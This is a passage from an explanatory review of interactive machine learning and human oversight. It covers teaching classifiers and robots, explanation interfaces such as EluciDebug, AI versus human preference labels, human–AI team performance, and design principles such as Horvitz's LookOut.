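To see what such a preference changes, suppose that a classifier gives a message a 30% chance of being urgent. If both kinds of error are equally bad, it should label the message "not urgent". If missing an urgent message is five times as bad as a false alarm, the expected costs are

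cost of "not urgent" = 0.3 × 5 = 1.5

cost of "urgent" = 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

so it should label the same message "urgent". The cut-off falls from 50% to 1/6, or about 17%. More labels could make the 30% estimate more accurate, but they would never tell the classifier about the factor of five. With a table of errors, users can express this preference without choosing a number. They still have to accept a trade-off, since catching more urgent messages this way also produces more false alarms.

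### When richer input makes things worse

A mistake in richer input can do more damage than a wrong label. Suppose a support worker remembers two furious messages about refunds and sets the classifier to treat "refund" as a sign of urgency. If only four of the 50 refund messages in her archive are urgent, a classifier that applies this rule literally will flag all 50, and 46 of those will be false alarms. A wrong label would have given the classifier incorrect information about only one message. The interface could reduce this risk by showing her all 50 messages before applying the change.

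A learner's attempts to communicate can also confuse people. In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe the first trial of Simon's questions, in which the robot couldn't speak. To request a small red circle, it pointed at the piece to replace, looked towards the small circles and turned its ears red. They told participants that Simon might try to communicate but didn't explain the gestures.

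According to Cakmak's thesis, five of the seven people who taught this version didn't recognise the gestures as questions. One interpretation was that red ears meant Simon was angry. These five taught less accurately, with an average F-score of 71% compared with 80% for the two people whose robot asked nothing, and they took longer. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance. In the later experiment with 24 people, Simon made its requests aloud, and the researchers explained beforehand that it could ask for a piece to be changed.

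## Does explaining the learner make people better teachers?

The teachers who thought Simon's red ears meant anger had the wrong mental model of the robot. One remedy is to tell people how the learner works. A teacher who knows what information the learner uses should be able to correct the cause of a mistake, instead of adding labels and hoping one helps.

Explaining the learner can make people better teachers only if the explanation improves their mental model of the learner and they have some way to act on that understanding. Their corrections also have to help with cases other than the one on the screen.

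### What people assume without an explanation

In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked 34 volunteers what they thought was going on inside a robot as it learned. The volunteers watched the same videos as in *Teaching is a Process*, which showed a cleaning robot and a box-pushing robot. After each video, they described the robot's goals, what it knew, how it made decisions and how it learned.

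People judged the robots' progress fairly well. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner at first and the box-pushing robot as faster later, which matched the robots' learning curves. They were less accurate about how the robots learned. The cleaning robot used Q-learning, so it stored only a score for each action in each state. Some people correctly mentioned positive and negative feedback, but others described reasoning that a Q-learner doesn't do. One wrote that "it split the room into four quadrants" and worked through them. In an earlier round of interviews, someone thought the learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward didn't include safety.

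A teacher who believes a robot already cares about safety might not criticise a near miss. Hilpert and colleagues did not test this, because their participants only watched. The researchers also asked participants directly about the robots' goals and knowledge, which may have encouraged them to attribute both to the robots.

### Fifteen minutes on a music recommender

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested whether a short lesson could correct such ideas. Their program, AuPair, ran personal radio stations. Users named an artist to start a station, then steered it by rating songs, complaining that a song was too mellow, or telling the station to prefer or avoid certain descriptions.

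All 62 participants had a 15-minute lesson on AuPair's controls. Thirty had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs. They learned, for example, that it compared artists by the words people use to describe them, and that distinctive words counted for more. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will influence a station's choice of songs more than "oldies". Everyone then used AuPair on their own for five days.

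The extra lesson improved people's understanding. Those who had it did better on questions about which action would achieve a given result, both straight after the lesson and five days later. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so using the program did not teach people how it worked. But using it did make the group without the lesson more confident in their own account of the program. Their confidence rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost the same as the other group's final 5.3, so by then it was impossible to tell from people's confidence which group understood the program better.

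It is less clear that the lesson made people better teachers. The lesson didn't significantly increase their satisfaction with the playlists, and people who understood the program better at the end were not reliably more satisfied. People whose understanding *improved* most during the five days were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, but this improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Amershi and colleagues report that people were more satisfied the more they learned, which is a little stronger than the data support.

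Kulesza and colleagues argue that better understanding led to better corrections. Among people who had the extra lesson, those whose understanding improved most used the controls more (a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.01 in the other group). But a standard test of the difference between these correlations gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the difference could be due to chance. Someone whose station was already improving might also have explored more and learned more as a result.

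### Asking a classifier "why?"

A person gave the AuPair lesson, but most software users have no one to teach them. In *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) built an email program that could answer nine kinds of question, such as why it would file a message under "Resumes" and not "Systems". It answered that question with a bar chart showing how important each word was to the two folders. Users who disagreed could drag a bar up or down, and the program immediately updated its predictions for the whole inbox.

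Twenty-two people spent 40 minutes sorting emails from the energy company Enron into five folders. They worked in pairs so that they would talk through what they were doing. Pairs ran into difficulty 29 times on average, with a range of 7 to 66, and filed only about 16 messages each.

The most common difficulty, 40% of the total, was choosing which of the program's roughly 6,000 words to adjust. One pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" in turn, and worried each time that the word could just as well belong to another folder. Another 28% of the difficulties concerned how a change had affected the predictions, including those for other messages. Pairs had as much trouble at the end of the session as at the beginning.

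People most often asked for specific advice about which words to change and by how much (42% of requests for information). A teacher who understands why a mistake happened may still not know how to fix it. According to Amershi and colleagues, most participants made their classifiers more accurate. But the study had no comparison group, and it was designed to find obstacles, not to measure whether the explanations helped.

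### How a user changes a word's weight

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tried to remove some of these obstacles. Their program, EluciDebug, started with only ten words and let users add or remove words. It had unlimited undo and marked every prediction that had just changed.

EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is in each folder:

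P(word in folder) = (real count + virtual count) / (all real counts + all virtual counts for the folder)

The real count is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages. The virtual count is normally 1, which prevents a word that has not appeared yet from getting a probability of zero. When a user drags a word's bar up, EluciDebug increases that word's virtual count, as if the word had appeared more often in that folder.

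In an invented example, a classifier sorts messages into Hockey and Baseball using four words. The two folders have the same number of messages, and the real word counts in each folder add up to 16. The user raises the virtual count of "goal" in Hockey from 1 to 6.

| Word | Hockey, before | Hockey, after | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 | (3 + 6)/25 = 0.36 | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 |
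| player | (5 + 1)/20 = 0.30 | (5 + 1)/25 = 0.24 | (7 + 1)/20 = 0.40 |
| season | (7 + 1)/20 = 0.40 | (7 + 1)/25 = 0.32 | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 |
| pitch | (1 + 1)/20 = 0.10 | (1 + 1)/25 = 0.08 | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 |

Suppose a message about hockey contains "goal" and "player" once each. To compare the folders, the classifier multiplies the probabilities of the two words. Before the change, this gives

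Hockey: 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06

Baseball: 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

Hockey's share is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.08), or 43%, so the message is classified as Baseball. The bars show the user that "goal" wrongly counts equally for both sports, so the user drags the word's Hockey bar up. The Hockey product becomes 0.36 × 0.24 = 0.086, which raises Hockey's share to 52%, and the message is now classified as Hockey.

But the probabilities in a folder have to add up to 1, so making "goal" more likely makes the other Hockey words less likely. Suppose another hockey message contains "season" and "player". It used to have a 60% chance of being Hockey (0.12 against 0.08). After the change, its Hockey product is 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.077, just below Baseball's 0.08, so it moves to Baseball even though it doesn't contain "goal". Side effects like this puzzled the pairs sorting the Enron emails. EluciDebug's markers at least show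 the user which messages have moved.

Later labels could also outweigh the user's correction. If the real counts in Hockey doubled and the virtual counts stayed the same, the probability of "goal" would fall from 0.36 to (6 + 6)/(32 + 9), or 0.29. EluciDebug therefore increases the virtual counts in proportion to the real ones, which keeps "goal" at 0.36.

### Was it the explanation or the labels?

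Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people 30 minutes to train a classifier to tell hockey messages from baseball messages, starting with five labelled examples of each. Forty people used EluciDebug. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, so they could only label messages.

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | 0 |
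| Final F-score, using a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F-score after retraining on the labels alone, using all words | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People in the EluciDebug group saw a better classifier during the session, and their F-score rose about twice as much per action. They didn't report a heavier workload, and they rated their program as slightly more helpful.

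The fourth row of the table, however, gives results for classifiers that the researchers retrained after the session, using every word in the messages people had labelled and ignoring any changes to individual words. The group that had only labelled messages now did better, because it had provided almost four times as many labels. EluciDebug users' classifiers also scored slightly higher on average when retrained this way on their 47 labels (0.87) than they had with explanations and word changes (0.85). When messages are plentiful and quick to label, half an hour of plain labelling may therefore be the better use of a teacher's time.

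EluciDebug has a clearer advantage when there are few messages to label. Kulesza and colleagues give the example of an engineer who wants her colleague's emails about hockey to go into a sports folder. By the time she has enough of these emails to train a classifier, the season may be over. With word controls, she can tell the classifier that "hockey" matters.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the controls, because EluciDebug users had both. People who understood their classifier better tended to produce better classifiers, but the correlation was modest (0.28). The test of understanding may also have exaggerated the difference between the groups. It asked people to explain how a new classifier would sort some short messages, and the researchers gave only the EluciDebug group a chart of that classifier's important words. Most of the difference came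 from words with no obvious link to the topic, which such a chart would help people spot. Even with explanations, people averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on how folder size affects predictions.

### Corrections that fix one case and spoil others

Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found that side effects like the one in the "goal" example can outweigh the benefit of fixing a mistake. They used experiments with people and computer simulations to study how people choose which features a classifier should use to tell positive from negative text. On average, the changes did not improve the model, and they could make it worse on new text.

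A sensible correction can do this. Suppose a film review says "The plot is thin, but I loved it", and the classifier calls it negative. The explanation shows that "plot" counted as evidence against the film. The user reasons that every film has a plot, removes the word, and sees that the classifier now calls the review positive.

But perhaps critics mention the plot more often when they dislike a film. Suppose "plot" is the deciding word in 30 reviews, of which 20 are negative and 10 are positive. With the word, the classifier calls all 30 negative and gets 20 right, while without it, the classifier calls all 30 positive and gets 10 right. Removing the word fixes the mistake the user saw, but the classifier now makes ten more mistakes overall.

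Wu and colleagues warn that rapid updates can be dangerous if they encourage people to make local changes without checking the effect on the whole model. This is a problem for the usual account of interactive machine learning, in which rapid, focused updates help people see what a correction did. People see the correction's effect on the example they are looking at, which may be the example most likely to improve.

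The amount of training data may partly explain why word changes helped in EluciDebug but not here. When only ten messages are labelled, someone who knows the two sports has information that is missing from the word counts. Counts from thousands of labelled reviews may be a better guide to "plot" than the user's intuition.

A better explanation could prevent some of these mistakes. Qu and colleagues (2024) developed methods to find features that look wrong to people but help predict sentiment, and to explain why they help. The methods succeeded at both in a study with 300 online participants. EluciDebug offered a simpler check by showing how many messages contained a word, so users could see whether it was common enough to be worth adding.

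### Explanations that influence the labels

Explanations can also help people who only provide labels. Rosenthal and Dey (2010) varied what a program showed people when it asked for a label. In their two studies, as Amershi and colleagues describe them, people categorised strangers' emails, judged whether strangers could be interrupted, and labelled sensor recordings of their own physical activity. People labelled most accurately when the program showed them enough context and its own prediction, but not its uncertainty.

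People who see the program's prediction may simply accept it, and label accuracy can hide this. Suppose a program is right about 80% of messages and a person working alone is right about 75%. If the person accepts every prediction, the labels become more accurate, but the program can't learn anything new from them because they are copies of its own output. Researchers who added both predictions and explanations to active learning found that what people saw anchored their judgements. The explanations also helped people decide how far to trust the model and encouraged richer feedback.

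The choice of examples can mislead a teacher even if every explanation is accurate. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this narrative bias. They built a dataset of 941 blue points and 100 red ones, with the red points in 25 small clusters. A learner that had found only a few of the clusters selected points near their edges for the teacher to label, because its predictions there were uncertain. It misclassified the red points in the other clusters with high confidence, so it didn't select them. As its predictions improved on the selected points, a teacher following its predictions and explanations would conclude that it had nearly finished learning.

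Popordanoska and colleagues propose showing the teacher a summary of the whole model and letting the teacher choose the examples. In their experiment, this exposed the missing clusters. However, the teacher was a program, and its best version always had information about which region contained the most mistakes. A person would have to work this out from the summary.

### What happens to trust

Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people by showing them what was wrong when they had no way to fix it. In later experiments with text classifiers, people wanted to give feedback whether or not they saw explanations, and whether the classifier was right about 75% or 95% of the time. Leaving out explanations therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because people still want to correct the mistakes they notice.

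Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) found in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* that asking people for feedback reduced their trust in a system and made them think it was less accurate. This may be because people who have to look for mistakes remember the ones they find.

Whether this matters depends on how much people trusted the system to begin with. Most of Simon's teachers stopped before the silent robot had narrowed its rules to one, so they might have kept teaching if they had trusted it a little less. Someone who already doubts a good classifier might give up on it if their trust fell further. To judge an explanation or a feedback button, a developer has to compare people's trust with how often the system is right, not just check whether trust goes up.

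### When an explanation helps

Explanation is most likely to help when the teacher knows something that isn't yet in the training data, as with the engineer and her hockey emails. She also needs to be able to correct any faults she finds through the explanation, and to see how each correction affects a broad sample of other cases. If she has thousands of examples and no special knowledge of the features, she may do better to ignore the explanation and keep labelling.

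It's easier to meet these conditions with naive Bayes than with most modern models. EluciDebug's bars show the numbers that the classifier multiplies, so changing a bar changes the prediction directly. A neural network has no such list of word weights. *LIMEADE* (2020) works around this with a simpler explanation of how the model behaves near one example. The user corrects the explanation, and the program turns the correction into artificial training examples and retrains the original model on them. But the explanation is only an approximation, so a reasonable correction could still have unexpected effects.

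A language model's reason for its answer is more text from the same model, and it may sound plausible without describing what led to the answer. Models can also argue convincingly for wrong answers. None of the experiments described here used a language model, so they don't show whether such reasons make people better at correcting one.

A teacher can check a stated reason by changing the input it refers to. Suppose a model rejects a job application, and the stated reason is that the applicant lacks a required certificate. The teacher can add the certificate and resubmit the application. If the model still rejects it, the missing certificate was not the whole reason, and a correction that dealt only with certificates would not have fixed the problem. If the model accepts it, the certificate made a difference in this case, but the teacher would need to try other applications before relying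 on the explanation more generally.

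## If people are imperfect teachers, can they be taken out of the loop?

People get tired, change their minds and approve commands they haven't read. Whether training could do without them depends on which of their jobs an AI system would take over: saying what they want, supplying the training signals, or checking the results. If a developer writes down a standard, has an AI system label a million answers by it, and never looks at what the trained model does, a person has done only the first of these jobs.

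### Working out goals from behaviour

If a system could work out what people want by watching them, nobody would have to tell it. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward function that explains the behaviour it observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that no amount of behaviour is enough by itself to reveal what people want.

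They describe a person using a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases. The system can observe only the resulting policy, p(R). Suppose a woman buys cake every day from a café that also sells fruit. At least three pairs of p and R fit her behavior.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she buys | What an assistant should bring her |
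|---|---|---|---|
| Cake (+1), not fruit (−1) | Takes the option she values most | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit (+1), not cake (−1) | Takes the option she values least | Cake | Fruit |
| Neither (0 for both) | Takes cake out of habit | Cake | Either |

The first two rows describe opposite goals, and we can't tell which is right by watching her in other shops. If we reverse both her wants and her way of choosing, the reversals cancel out and she behaves the same. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour. If she says she wants cake, then under the second account she is saying the opposite of what she wants.

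When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account. The second row needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the first. The habit account may even be simpler than the true one, because a realistic account of a person has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with evidence about human biases but present it as a conjecture.

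RLHF relies on an assumption about the planner too. Developers can multiply the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β, which represents how reliably a rater picks the better answer. If a rater picks A over B 80% of the time, setting β to 1 puts A's score 1.39 above B's, but setting β to −1 puts B ahead by the same amount and fits the choices just as well. Developers use a positive β because they assume people usually pick the answer they think is better, which is sensible, but they can't confirm it from the choices alone.

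One reply is that modest assumptions may be enough, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves hoped. They point out that people judge each other's wishes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Assuming that the woman gets what she wants more often than not already rules out the second row.

It is hard to choose between two plausible explanations of a person's behavior. Someone who buys cake may prefer it, or may want to eat less of it and give in at the counter. Researchers have built systems that infer a bias, such as short-sighted planning, along with the person's preferences, but these systems can only find biases their designers thought to include.

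The argument shows that a system needs some assumption it can't get from behaviour, but not that a person has to keep supplying one. A developer could write the assumption in once, and a language model may absorb many such assumptions from human writing. A better reason to keep people involved is that they often settle what they want only after seeing what the learner produces.

### Replacing the rater

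In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads two answers and picks one, and training then proceeds as in RLHF. Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds a written list of principles. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model uses these principles to criticise answers and produce preferences, which reduces the need for human labels about harmlessness.

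Other tasks don't need a judge of quality, because a program can compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests, and give a reward if it passes. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, note that simple rules like these often can't capture complex human preferences.

Somebody also has to design the tests. Suppose a program should sort a list of numbers, but the test checks only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would pass every time. An automatic checker will keep applying the faulty test, so the process still depends on human judgement, now in designing the test rather than in providing labels.

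AI judges do well in most comparisons with human raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, reports that RLAIF can match RLHF on summarisation and dialogue at much lower cost. *TaP* (2025) compared how people and language models judged answers to 300 prompts. People agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, and their agreement with the models reached 90%. The models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, which could mean they are more accurate or make the same mistakes.

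Human labels aren't a reliable standard to measure against, either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review which found that most of the major RLHF papers it covered did not report how often their annotators agreed.

### What the same money buys

Most earlier comparisons used equal numbers of human and AI labels, although human labels cost far more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the two at equal cost. They estimated that a human preference costs $1.30, while an AI-generated one costs about one cent on the helpfulness task and two cents on the summarisation task. For helpfulness, $1,000 buys 769 human preferences or about 98,000 AI ones.

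They trained three open models of seven or eight billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then on the preferences. They measured each model's quality by how often an AI judge preferred its answers to reference answers. At every budget up to $1,000, models trained on AI data matched or beat those trained on human data.

The AI data gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data kept improving the models, and at $13,000 it overtook the best AI result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarisation. One model's summarisation win rate fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human preferences, and took about 6,000 to recover.

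This is good evidence that a developer with a small budget should generate the data, but it doesn't show that AI systems judge answers better than people do. The human datasets came with their own answers, some written years earlier, while a newer model wrote the answers in the AI data. Since training began by imitating the preferred answers, better-written answers could explain much of the gain, regardless of who chose between them. The cost of a cent per preference also excludes any human feedback that went into the models that wrote and judged the answers.

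The AI judge might favour AI-generated data too. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with the judge 72% and 76% of the time, and with each other 80% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, so their judgements gave little basis for evaluating the judge on that task.

### A smaller number of human labels

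An AI judge can be wrong in a consistent direction. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines the judge's bias as any difference between the probability that it prefers an answer and the probability that people do. For example, a judge is biased if it prefers the shorter of two answers 45% of the time when people prefer it 60% of the time. Collecting more of the judge's labels won't correct this bias, just as collecting more human labels won't correct errors that the raters share.

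A few human labels can reveal the gap. If people and the judge label the same sample, and people choose the shorter answer 15 percentage points more often, a developer can add 15 points to the judge's rate on other data. *DeDPO* (2026) applied a bias correction to image generators and, with 25% human and 75% AI labels, did about as well as ordinary training on human labels alone. Mixing the two kinds of label without the correction worked less well. Banerjee and colleagues also found that mixed data usually did worse than the better of the two sources.

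Liu and colleagues used people mainly to find the learner's mistakes. Annotators carefully checked a small set of preferences, and language models labelled many more, using similar human-checked cases as examples. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human ones. For each pair the reward model got wrong, the program fetched up to eight similar pairs to be labelled, but it fetched only one for a pair the model got right with 90% confidence.

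After eight rounds of this, the process ran without people and produced 26 million preferences. The largest of the resulting reward models beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, and removing parts of the process showed that the human labels had contributed. These labels weren't purely human, though, because the annotators could use search engines and AI assistants as long as they made the final decision.

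Whether an AI judge can replace a rater also depends on why the developer asked the rater. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the developers' own standards to more cases than the developers could judge. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something, such as what most people find offensive. Under *authority*, they have a right to help decide how the system behaves. An accurate AI judge could replace raters in the first two roles. But if people have a right to help decide, an AI judge that correctly predicts their answers still doesn't let them decide. People also choose the principles in Constitutional AI, and their choice matters more when one list is used for millions of labels.

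### Models teaching models

AI systems can also take over the teacher's job of explaining what went wrong. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, June 2026) tested thirteen open language models as both students and teachers. The student attempted a problem. If an automatic checker rejected the answer, the teacher gave written feedback and the student tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The teacher normally didn't know the right answer.

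Students often improve just by trying again, so the researchers compared the teacher's feedback with retries alone and with feedback the student wrote for itself. The table gives the average share of problems solved within ten attempts.

| Problems | Retries alone | Student's own feedback | Best teacher for each student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 43.9% | 48.6% | 60.5% |
| Competitive programming | 52.8% | 57.0% | 68.7% |
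| Language puzzles | 12.0% | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2% | 26.9% | 33.2% |

A good teacher helped in every case, but the student mattered more. Depending on the type of problem, the choice of student explained 77% to 97% of the variation in improvement, and the choice of teacher explained 1% to 12%. In comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the one that was worse at solving the problems got better results 29% to 41% of the time.

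These percentages probably understate how much the teacher matters. "Improvement" includes what the student would have gained from retries alone, regardless of the teacher. The students also ranged from one billion to 120 billion parameters, and with a narrower range, differences between students would have accounted for less of the variation. For a single student, the difference between its best and worst teacher could still be large.

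None of the teachers was human, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done worse. The feedback also affected only the current conversation, because nobody retrained the students. In every column of the table, a checker with access to the right answers or tests determined when to stop. The models replaced the person who explains mistakes, but they still relied on problems that someone had already made checkable.

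### Does a human check improve the result?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested the intuition that adding a person to check an AI system's work should make the result at least as good. It combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

The table gives their results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative number means the combination did worse.

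| Experiments | Compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| All | People alone | +0.64 |
| All | The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Choosing between set options | The better of the two alone | −0.27 |
| Creating text, images or other content | The better of the two alone | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | The better of the two alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | The better of the two alone | −0.54 |

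AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was stronger alone. It did better than either alone when people were the stronger party. It may also have done so in creative tasks, but there were only 34 such results and the gain wasn't reliably different from zero. The effect of combining people and AI did differ between creative tasks and decisions by a statistically significant amount.

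Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative skill with two tasks that used the same experimental design. In classifying birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 81%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people alone 55%, and together they reached 69%.

A person who overrules the AI corrects some of its mistakes but also changes some of its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose people overruled it on 20 of every 100 hotel reviews, correcting eight mistakes and introducing twelve. Accuracy would fall from 73% to 69%, as it did in the experiment. With only two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the person picks. Someone who is worse at the task will probably also be worse at picking cases where the AI is wrong.

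Despite these results, people may still be able to learn to check AI well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the same studies and found that most had not told participants whether their decisions were right. Combinations performed somewhat better in the studies that gave this feedback, although the evidence is tentative. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

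Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated their earlier work to cover generative AI, combining results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies had tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways too. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some errors may remain.

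### Who directs and reviews the work

In the experiments, someone else had chosen the task and knew the right answer. People who work with AI agents often have to decide what is worth doing as well as whether it was done properly. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its agents could now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

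People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to deploy a system. Over the previous six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

That figure shows that people were involved, but not that the agents would have failed without them. An intervention could have corrected a serious error or just added a preference. The figure also means that some long tasks succeeded with no intervention. The company measured this itself, used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

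Reviewing the agents' work takes time too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

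| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Human work increased even though the percentages fell. If the percentages apply to the same periods as the 3.1-fold growth, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, and the number with no human review rose about ninefold.

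He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature shortly after an AI-written change. This is some evidence that much of the human review had been unnecessary. However, these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The company had also chosen its own ways of using AI, so results may differ at other companies.

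Human reviewers increasingly use AI as well. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that 79% used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used it to draft comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let it comment autonomously. Most (89%) said they checked whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid.

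### Remove people, or keep them?

The case for removing people is strongest for tasks where AI is already better and a reliable test can show it. A person who overrules the AI on such a task will often make the result worse, and could spend that time on work that has no reliable test. Human approval may also give false reassurance if the reviewer has stopped reading. As AI improves, more tasks should become like the hotel reviews and fewer like the birds.

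This argument uses average accuracy, which can mislead when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 999 are harmless and gain 1 point each, and one deletes a database and loses 5,000 points. A reviewer who catches the deletion half the time but also blocks 50 harmless actions lowers the share of correct decisions from 99.9% to about 95%, yet raises the expected total from −4,001 to −1,551 points. An AI reviewer that caught more deletions with the same number of false alarms would do better still, so this example supports having a reviewer but doesn't show that the reviewer must be a person.

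The case for keeping people is stronger when the AI reviewer might share the faults of the system it checks. If each of two reviewers misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same faults, 10% get through however many such reviewers the company adds. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that RLAIF can work even when the model giving feedback and the model receiving it started as the same model. This makes RLAIF convenient, but the shared starting point makes the two models more likely to share blind spots.

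A human reviewer isn't automatically independent either. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that people and AI systems may rely on the same literature and conventional assumptions. Someone who reads only the AI's summary of a change is even less independent, because the summary may leave out a fault in the change.

A company can test whether it still needs human reviewers by giving experts a random sample of the changes that AI has approved. If they examined 1,000 changes and found no serious faults, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. That rate might be acceptable for the colour of a button but not for a payment system. Somebody also has to decide which faults count as serious.

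## Which design rules keep people usefully involved?

A person can decide which faults are serious only if the system shows them the faults and gives them a practical way to respond. Researchers have been writing design rules for this since the 1990s. Nearly all the rules sound sensible, but some conflict, so it helps to know how each set came about.

### When to act and when to ask

In the late 1990s, some researchers wanted software agents to act on people's behalf, while others wanted better tools that people would operate themselves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two, so that either the person or the software could take the next step. Its 12 principles include making a service easy to start and stop, limiting the harm from wrong guesses, and doing less when the software is unsure.

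He illustrated them with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability p that they would want to schedule an appointment. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in the details, whichever had the highest expected utility:

expected utility = p × (value if the user wants the service) + (1 − p) × (value if not)

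Take these invented values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fill in the appointment | 1.0 | 0 |

If there is a 50% chance that the user wants help, doing nothing is worth 0.65, asking is worth 0.75 and acting without asking is worth 0.5, so LookOut should ask. By the same calculation, it should do nothing when the chance is below 33% and act without asking when it is above 78%. If the user is busy and a needless question is worth only 0.5, asking is best only between 50% and 71%.

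LookOut's choice between acting and asking is only as reliable as its estimate of the probability that the user wants an appointment. If it assigns 90% to messages where the user wants one half the time, it will act when it should have asked. Horvitz collected timing data from several users and found that they wanted more time before an offer of help when the message was long. He didn't test whether software that follows the 12 principles works better than software that doesn't.

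### Six principles from the literature

*A Review of User Interface Design for Interactive Machine Learning* (Dudley and Kristensson, 2018) draws six principles from published studies. Designers should make the task's goals and constraints explicit, help people understand the model's uncertainty, and capture what people intend as well as what they enter. They should also present data efficiently, allow rich interaction and keep people engaged.

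The evidence for these rules is uneven. Colouring results by the model's confidence looked promising in one program, but it didn't improve users' performance in a speech recogniser Kristensson had studied earlier. Dudley and Kristensson acknowledge that the advice to make goals explicit is partly a hypothesis. They also describe how a visible goal distracted users of CueFlik, an image-search tool. When researchers added a plot of model reliability, users began to treat raising the plotted number as their main objective.

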